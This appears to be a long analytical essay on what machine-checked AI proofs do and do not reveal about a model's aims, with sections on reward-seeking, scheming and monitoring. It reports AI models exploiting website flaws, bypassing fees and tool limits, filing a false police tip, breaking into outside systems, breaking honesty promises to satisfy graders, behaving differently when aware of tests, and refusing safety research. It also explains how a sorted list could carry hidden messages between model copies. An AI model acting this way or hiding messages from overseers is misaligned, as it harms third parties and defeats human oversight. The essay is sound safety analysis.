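| The conclusion does not follow | 0.1 |
| The conclusion follows, but the step misapplies its rule or adds nothing new | 0.3 |
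| The step passes every check | 1 |

A step that used p3 and p4 to conclude that Alex has no access would score 0.1, because someone who isn't a manager may have access for another reason. Some rules are harder to apply than others, so the program compares each score with the recent average for steps that name the same rule.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if every step supporting the answer passes the Z3 check, the premises imply the answer. The proof goes through the steps in order. The first conclusion follows from the premises alone, and each later one follows from the premises and conclusions already established.

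The guarantee holds only if the formal premises mean the same as the English ones and do not contradict each other, each step cites only premises and earlier steps, and the parser, Z3 and the rule checker all work correctly. These are versions of the two conditions on any certificate, statement fidelity and a sound checker. However, Z3 is a much larger program to trust than a kernel.

To see whether the results depended on Z3, Zhang and colleagues rechecked 31,588 steps written by one of their models before and after training. Two other solvers and Isabelle accepted every one of the 18,734 steps that Z3 had accepted. This is good evidence that the model did not improve by exploiting a bug in Z3. But all four checks started from the same parsed formulas, so a parsing mistake could have affected all of them.

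The most informative result comes from retraining the model Qwen3-8B without the step checks. This version still received credit for correct answers, with that credit going only to the steps that supported them. The percentages below are for the hardest problems.

| Training | Correct answers | Steps whose conclusion follows | Steps that apply the rule they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step checks | 90.3% | 82.5% | 57.7% |
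| Full PROOF-R1 | 92.6% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

Judged only by their answers, these models look almost the same, which matches what Uesato and colleagues found with human feedback. Training a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, mostly improved how often it named the right rule. The share of steps that applied their named rule rose from 18.9 to 41.2 percent, but the share whose conclusion followed rose only from 67.6 to 70.2 percent, so nearly a third of its steps were still invalid after training.

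PROOF-R1 also treats the free-form thinking differently from most training methods. No program checks it, and the update applies scores only to the text of the listed steps, so a bad habit in the thinking is not directly rewarded when the proof passes. The habit may still change during training, because the same network writes both the thinking and the steps.

### Valid steps from rewards for answers alone

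Models can learn to write mostly valid reasoning steps without being rewarded for them. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on synthetic logic problems. One example states that Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, that anything with both properties is a mammal, and that no mammal is a bird. The model has to pick the one statement out of four that follows from these facts, such as "Alice is not a bird". It received a reward of 1 for the right choice in the required format and 0 otherwise.

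They then audited the model's reasoning on 500 new problems with four attempts at each, looking only at attempts that ended in the right answer. A program extracted every plain assertion, such as "Alice is a mammal", and skipped anything marked as a supposition. A theorem prover checked whether each assertion followed from the facts. For comparison, they also audited a copy of the model that had learned by imitating correct proofs.

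| | Rewarded for final answers | Trained to imitate correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 2,000 attempts | 1,768 | 1,941 |
| Assertions per right answer | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Assertions that follow from the facts | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Right answers supported by earlier assertions | 89.4% | 97.7% |

The 94.6 percent is impressive for a model that never got feedback on a step. But the percentages understate the gap between the two models, because the answer-rewarded model writes much more. On average, it made nearly three assertions per right answer that did not follow from the facts, while the imitating model made about one for every eight right answers. Some of these assertions may belong to lines of thought that the model later dropped. The 89.4 percent is probably too low, because the audit counts some valid arguments by elimination as unsupported.

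The design of the problems helps explain the result. Each wrong option came with its own chain of facts and rules, which the researchers had broken by removing or reversing one item. A model can't easily guess from how an option looks, so it has to follow the chains to earn the reward. When problems allow a shortcut, rewarding correct answers may teach the model the shortcut instead.

Training the model to imitate proofs also lowered its average score on eight other benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, from 49.4 to 24.1 percent, while rewarding answers raised the score to 55.7. Developers who want a generally capable model therefore have a reason to reward answers, even if the written reasoning is less tidy.

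Wang and colleagues call this a "proof-faithfulness audit". Like Perrier's type checks, it checks only the written steps, so it doesn't measure reasoning faithfulness in the sense used here. Suppose a model chose "Alice is not a bird" because it had learned that options containing "not" were often right, then wrote out the correct argument from fur to mammal to not a bird. The response would pass the audit, because every assertion would follow from the facts and the answer would have full support.

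If a model misread a rule but reported its reasoning accurately, the audit would also count the resulting assertion as an error. Testing faithfulness takes experiments like the hint tests described earlier.

PROOF-R1 has the same limitation as the audit. The program traces back from the answer to recover the steps the model cited, but those may not be the steps that led it to the answer.

### Habits that spread with the reward

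A habit that earns no reward itself can still spread if it tends to accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, the equation is:

```
change in the trait's average = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward
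```

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait earn more on average than attempts without it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a theorem and begins 20 of them by working out what the grader will check. The kernel accepts 10 of those 20 attempts and 10 of the other 80. The average reward is 0.2, and the covariance is 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.06. The equation gives a change of 0.3, so the trait goes from 20 percent of attempts to 50 percent. Counting gives the same figure, since 10 of the 20 accepted attempts had the trait.

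These numbers are made up, and a real training step changes a model far less. But Soubki and colleagues report that estimates from the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO. The kernel in the example never detects the habit. It also doesn't reward a model for describing its search truthfully, so truthful descriptions spread only if they happen to accompany accepted proofs.

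Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure them. According to the paper's summary, discussion of the subject has so far been mostly qualitative.

Researchers worry about reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain that it is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what the developers want. They compare this to a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect had always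 been there.

Their method separates the two by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the same model on invented documents that describe opposite grader preferences. For instance, one set describes a grader that rewards finished tasks and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. They then give both copies the same task. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is. Stating the preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

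Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
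| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On 14 coding evaluations, the models' programming style also shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences during training, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Their sensitivity to the preferences of other authorities, such as users, changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

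Someone reading the models' reasoning would have missed some of this behavior. In another set of tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent.

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards may not always produce reward-seekers. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after such training, but did not find it. This was one person's project on one model.

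Højmark and colleagues' experiments used coding and alignment tasks, and Apollo Research's framework concerns reinforcement learning in general. Neither is specifically about proofs, so what they imply for proof training is a matter of argument.

Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A kernel is much harder to cheat than most graders, so training on its verdicts should rarely reward cheating, as long as people write the theorem statements. If the model writes them, it can earn the reward with an easier statement, and the silent corrections by AI translators may be an early result of such training.

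But when the grader is hard to fool, training also can't distinguish a model that aims to pass the kernel's check from one that aims to write a correct proof. Both submit the same files and earn the same rewards until one of them comes across a bug in the grader.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when an AI system trains on more diverse tasks. Working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, while a trick for proving inequalities helps only with inequalities. If this is right, a system trained only on Lean proofs has less to gain from thinking about graders than a general-purpose model for which proofs are one task among thousands.

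Højmark and colleagues' method could directly test whether training on proofs makes a model more responsive to its grader's preferences. Researchers could take the model from before and after that training and make two copies of each version, teaching one copy that the grader prefers short proofs and the other that it prefers heavily commented ones. The kernel accepts both kinds, so if the two copies' proofs differed more after the training than before, that would be evidence of such an effect.

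## What a checked proof does not show about intent and choice of goals

Training on a kernel's verdicts can't separate a model that aims to write correct proofs from one that aims to pass the check, and neither can a person who reads only the finished proofs. This makes no difference to the theorems. But the people responsible for an AI system have to decide what work to give it next, how closely to watch it and what to do with its results, and for that they need answers to other questions:

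1. What was the system trying to do?
2. Why did it choose this goal, or this way of pursuing a goal that someone gave it?
3. What did it do on the way to the result?
4. What did it find and not report?
5. How will it act where nobody can check the result?
6. Should anyone publish or use the result?

### Two systems with opposite aims

Suppose a company asks two AI systems to prove that its login program never accepts a wrong password. One is helpful and wants the program to be secure. The other is scheming. It wants the company to trust it enough to let it write code that nobody checks, and delivering a good proof would help it earn that trust. The two systems submit identical Lean files. The theorem statement is the one the company intended, and every kernel accepts the proof.

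If two systems produce the same proof file, any test that reads only that file must give the same result for both, however the systems differ. This applies to a kernel, a human expert and a lie detector trained on a billion examples.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

```
odds that the author is scheming, after reading the file
    = odds before × P(this file | scheming) / P(this file | helpful)
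```

A schemer and a system that isn't scheming would both submit this file, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the system is a schemer don't change. A company that thought there was a 1 percent chance it was dealing with a schemer should still think so after the kernel accepts the proof. The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so it supports the theorem regardless of the author but carries no information about the author's aims.

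Real systems with different aims might write different files, which would move the fraction away from 1. A system trying to exploit a kernel bug would need something unusual in its proof, and a reviewer could find it. But the scheming system in the example has no reason to write an unusual file, because an ordinary correct proof serves its purpose.

Even people who can talk to a model may fail to find its goal. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, as an ordinary customer would, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that it failed. Even that team had much more to work with than someone who has only a finished proof. The experiment may not carry over to real cases, because the training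 taught the model to conceal its objective but also left documents that made the cause easier to trace than it would be in a model whose bad behavior arose by accident.

### A long record of accepted proofs

One accepted proof may be little evidence of a system's aims, but a thousand from the same system seem to justify some trust in it. How much trust depends on which kind of bad system people are worried about. In the table below, an overseer initially thinks a system is probably honest and gives each of two bad alternatives a 1 percent chance. The numbers are made up and are based on the assumptions that all three kinds of system are equally good at mathematics and that the overseer would notice any attempt to cheat.

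| Kind of system | Chance beforehand | Chance after 1,000 proofs and no attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98% | 98.99% |
| Careless: tries to cheat on 1 task in 100, at random | 1% | 0.00004% |
| Strategic: cheats only where nobody can check | 1% | 1.01% |

A careless system would get through 1,000 tasks without an attempt only about four times in 100,000, so the record nearly rules out that possibility. It is not evidence against a strategic system, which would have produced the same record. The probability that the system is strategic rises slightly, because the careless alternative is now very unlikely.

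Formal proofs are a poor place to look for strategic behaviour. A capable model can easily detect that a kernel will check its work, and it has almost nothing to gain from cheating, so even a strategic system would behave well in all of these situations.

Current models behave differently when they don't seem to be under test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in none of a set of test scenarios. When researchers at Anthropic damped the internal activity that represents awareness of being tested, it misbehaved in about 8 percent of them. This result came from altering the model's internal activity, so it doesn't predict how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, but it does show that the clean score depended partly on the model recognising a test.

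A model's record is better evidence of how it will behave if it comes from the kind of work that people intend to hand over. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set up situations in which a model works as a coding assistant inside an AI company and could sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety-related research, which would also delay the work, but openly. These results are much better evidence about how a model will treat safety research than any number of theorems, though a model that recognised the test could have behaved well only for that reason.

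### Using only certified results

Another reply is that a system's aims don't matter as long as people use only its certified results. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, develops this idea into a general plan with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

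For a program that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how doses change a patient's blood sugar, allowing for differences between patients. The specification might be that blood sugar stays within a safe range with at least a given probability. An untrusted AI could write the program, and the pump would run it only if it came with a valid proof. In proof-carrying code, a computer accepts a program from an untrusted source because of the proof that comes with it. This approach extends that idea to machines that act on the physical world.

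Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols and not the world. A guarantee about a patient is only as reliable as the model of the patient, and nobody has a complete model of a human body or the measurements it would need. Dickson therefore doubts that proofs can give strong guarantees against the physical threats people most fear from advanced AI. The proposal partly allows for this, since its guarantees can be probabilities and its world models can include uncertainty. But someone has to set bounds on that uncertainty, and the proof can't show that the bounds are right.

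Results since 2024 fit both positions. Claude's proofs that 123 software libraries don't crash rely on a world model, in this case a mathematical model of a processor. The model is good because people designed the processor to follow a written description. No comparable model exists for a body, a market or a police force. It is therefore reasonable to accept certified work on software and chips from a system with unknown aims, but in other areas the plan is still mostly a research programme.

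### The freedom that a specification leaves

Even in software, the argument for ignoring aims needs the specification to cover everything that people care about. Consider a hospital that wants a program to sort a waiting list by priority. A natural specification in Lean is:

```
structure Patient where
  name : String
  priority : Nat

def Sorts (f : List Patient → List Patient) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Perm l ∧
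    (f l).Pairwise (fun a b => a.priority ≤ b.priority)
```

The definition correctly describes sorting. It requires the output to contain the same patients as the input, with nobody placed before a patient with a smaller priority number. But if ten patients all have priority 2, any of their 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders satisfies the specification. A program that always picks the order its author likes best can therefore have a valid proof.

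The author could use this freedom to favour someone, for instance by always putting patients with certain names first. The author could also use it to send messages. A choice among 3,628,800 possibilities carries about 22 bits of information, because 2²² is a little over four million. That is enough to spell any four-letter word, and 1,000 such lists could carry several hundred words. Another copy of the same AI model could read the message while everyone else saw correctly sorted lists.

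In this case the repair is easy. The hospital can require a stable sort, which keeps patients of equal priority in order of arrival, so that exactly one output satisfies the specification. Or a small trusted program can put patients of equal priority in alphabetical order before anyone uses the list, which destroys any message hidden in their order. Both repairs depend on somebody noticing that the original specification allows more than one order. When the output is a program, a circuit or a report, far more outputs are acceptable, and usually nobody can list the ways in which they differ.

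Proofs leave the same kind of freedom, because a formal statement fixes what the theorem claims but the author chooses the lemmas, their names and their order. Someone who wants only the theorem can remove this freedom by throwing the proof away once it is checked. On the wiki Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky described an extreme version called the "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle", an imaginary AI whose proofs go straight to a checker, so that people learn only whether a given statement is provable. Very little can go wrong when people receive only that one bit, but Yudkowsky noted that it is hard to find a question whose one-bit answer would do much good.

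Mathematicians also want to keep proofs and build on them. Within days of the Riemann proof's release, volunteers were rewriting it, mapping it and looking for tools to reuse. Anyone who does this is working with choices the generator made, none of which the certificate covers.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Instructions in ordinary language leave even more freedom than a formal specification does. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude used some of that freedom on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a token or a fee to reach data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

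Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. In a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it wrote that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

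That list is a specification with a gap. Nobody had thought to forbid sending the police an invented tip about a murder, because any person would have known not to. If someone had translated the list word for word into a formal specification, a proof that the model obeyed it might well have succeeded.

Most of the reported cases follow a pattern Anthropic calls "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says it is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

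Persistence also makes an agent good at proving theorems. The agents that solved Erdős problems succeeded by trying again after each error message. The kernel kept them from getting around the requirement that the proof be valid, but it enforces no other restriction. If an agent bypassed a paywall to read a lemma it needed, its Lean file would be the same as if it had been given access to the paper.

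A model can pursue the right goal by unacceptable means, as a more serious set of incidents showed. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic concluded that the models had been trying to solve the assigned exercises throughout, had sometimes tried to stop the task, and had not tried to hide what they did. These findings are fairly reassuring on the first question on the list, about what the system was trying to do, but the break-ins are not reassuring on the third, about what it did on the way. Checking only that an exercise was solved, or that a proof was accepted, would not answer either question.

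### Choosing which question to answer

*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left all the mathematical choices to the model. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but in August 2026 it answered a different question, proving that at least 67.2 percent of the relevant zeros lie on the line where all of them would lie if the hypothesis is true. The best earlier bound was 41.6 percent.

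After its first 650 ideas had failed, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Only two developed the key mathematical ideas, and 13 others gave them ideas. Another 30 looked for new ideas but found none, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the first paper. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The new bound combines a recent line of work on the spacing of zeros with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

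Comparator accepted the Lean version, so the bound is right, but the certificate doesn't show why Claude changed the question. Claude might have worked on the hypothesis to the end and noticed the bound along the way, as Anthropic describes it. It might also have given up early and looked for a nearby result that would impress its supervisors, as a reward-seeking model might. The Lean file is consistent with both accounts. The difference matters little here because the bound is a real advance, but a company that asked for a safety analysis and received a different, easier and equally correct one would want to know which had happened.

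The proof also doesn't establish that the result is new or that the paper gives proper credit. A kernel would accept the proof whatever references the paper listed. Claude's helpers downloaded 54 papers to make sure nobody had already found the bound. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic posted a revised version of Claude's paper with more historical background. The announcement now credits a mathematician named Aryan, whom the first version had left out, with the first step in the line of work that Claude had built on.

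Choosing good questions is a separate skill from proving things, and models are much worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals that Claude had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed clearly. A model sees both proposals in a pair and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

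The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would pick it 77 percent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best score was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

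*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares what models propose with what human researchers go on to publish. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, AI agents fell well short of the human communities. They found the directions people were working on more easily than the concrete approaches. In blind expert ratings, the AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that the agents were mostly not seeing opportunities that people had missed.

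Both benchmarks treat human judgement as the standard, so a model with better taste than its judges would also score badly. This is possible in principle, but nothing in the results suggests it, and the experts' low ratings for the most original AI ideas count against it.

These results matter for the fifth question on the list, about work that nobody can check. Baig and colleagues give two examples from safety research: forecasting the risks of future systems and telling when a model is deceptive. Companies may want to hand this work to AI, but a model's success with theorems gives them very little reason to think it will do the work well, whatever its aims.

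### Deciding whether to publish

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, written by an internal Claude model, with proofs checked in Lean. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the points nearest to the origin is thought to be hard even for quantum computers, and new encryption standards rely on that difficulty. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes an attack.

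The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows much more slowly than was thought possible. The panel found that the attack doesn't break the current US standards, but it expects the attack to improve and advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards.

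A theorem about how an attack's running time grows does little to show how dangerous the attack is. Suppose a theorem guarantees that an attack on a problem of size n takes at most n^(c · log₂ n) steps for some constant c. If n is 256, then log₂ n is 8. With c = 1, the attack takes at most 2⁶⁴ steps, which a rich government could manage on ordinary computers. With c = 3, the limit is 2¹⁹² steps, which nobody could manage. The theorem is true in both cases. These figures are invented and don't describe Claude's algorithm, but they show why experts had to study the details after the kernel had checked the proof. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that formal correctness doesn't establish that the Lean code matches every claim in the papers.

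Anthropic then had to decide whether to publish, and the certainty of the proofs made that decision more serious without settling it. Publication warns the people who maintain encrypted systems, but it also helps anyone who wants to improve the attack, including governments that may be storing encrypted messages now to read later. Secrecy had drawbacks too. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes weeks of vague social media posts by employees and alarmed talk among cryptographers before the papers came out. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that after publication, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to the new kind of encryption. That looks like a good outcome, though it is too early to know how attackers will use the papers.

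Checking submitted proofs also can't reveal results that a system found but didn't report. If the model in this case had found all four results and submitted only the three that support the security of lattice systems, the kernel would have accepted all three. Every statement would have been true, but readers would have been more confident in lattice cryptography than the model's findings justified.

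### Reading the model's reasoning

The obvious place to look for the missing result is the model's chain of thought, which is evidence about the model only to the extent that it reflects what the model was doing. The faithfulness of the reasoning therefore still matters fully here, even though it is irrelevant to whether a checked theorem is true.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should use this evidence while they have it. They say today's models have to write out intermediate steps on hard tasks because they can't hold everything in their internal activity, so a plan to do something complicated and harmful is likely to show up in the text. They call the opportunity fragile because further training could make the text less informative, especially if developers reward reasoning that looks good.

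How much an overseer can learn from reading a model's reasoning depends on how faithful that reasoning is. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an overseer reads its reasoning and finds nothing. If a model with a hidden aim would reveal it 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. At 25 percent, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted to using a hint, the chance falls only to 0.75 percent. Nobody knows the real rate for hidden aims, and a model would have more reason to conceal an aim than a hint.

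Reasoning that mentions a bad plan is much stronger evidence than reasoning that doesn't. Part of what Anthropic knows about the cybersecurity incidents comes from what the models wrote. Its researchers also edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, and let Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions. This test is better than asking the model about its motives because it rules out one innocent explanation, that the model attacked only because it was sure it was in a simulation.

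Models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, though. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. We would expect this as models become more capable if Korbak and colleagues are right that models write out their steps because they have to.

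### Activity logs

Ordinary software logs a model's commands, downloads and submitted forms, so the log doesn't depend on the model's honesty. It is the best evidence of what a system did on the way to its result. In the zeta case, Anthropic published both Claude's explanation of how it reached the bound and detailed transcripts of the process, so a mathematician can compare the two. A reader could look in the transcripts, which cover some 2,400 commands, to find out when Claude turned from the Riemann hypothesis to the easier question.

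Logs help only if somebody reads them. The false police tip went out on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic had reviewed about 141,000 transcripts to find the first three break-ins, and that the review missed a separate batch. The wider scan found a fourth break-in, which dated from January.

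Automatic monitoring can shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible design for actions that someone has thought of in advance, but it wasn't built to stop a model from filling in a form on a website that its task had sent it to.

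### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, which could in principle reveal an aim that appears in neither its reasoning nor its actions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a snapshot of internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in words. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot.

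Researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. Such unstated beliefs could undermine a good record, and reading the chain of thought would have missed them. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, which was necessary because training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, only for helping the second model rebuild the numbers.

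They also tested the method in a setting close to the 2025 audit, on a model they had deliberately given a bad aim. AI agents given the descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with the model than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. A planted aim is probably easier to find than one that nobody intended. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, and that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

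### Keeping the choice of goals with people

Overseers can avoid some of these questions by choosing the problems themselves. In the Erdős experiments, people picked the problems and wrote the statements, and the DeepMind agent couldn't edit the part of the file that contained the target. Such an agent may still have aims of its own, but it has little room to act on them, and nobody has to ask why it chose a particular theorem.

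Experts also often disagree about which research goals to choose. Baig and colleagues found that before any discussion, experienced researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only about 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. People therefore choose research goals better than current models do, but only when they take time over it, and the number of results models can produce is growing much faster than the hours experts have.

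Leaving every choice to people would also have had a drawback in the zeta case. Sumner had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a system allowed to submit only that would have returned nothing in August.
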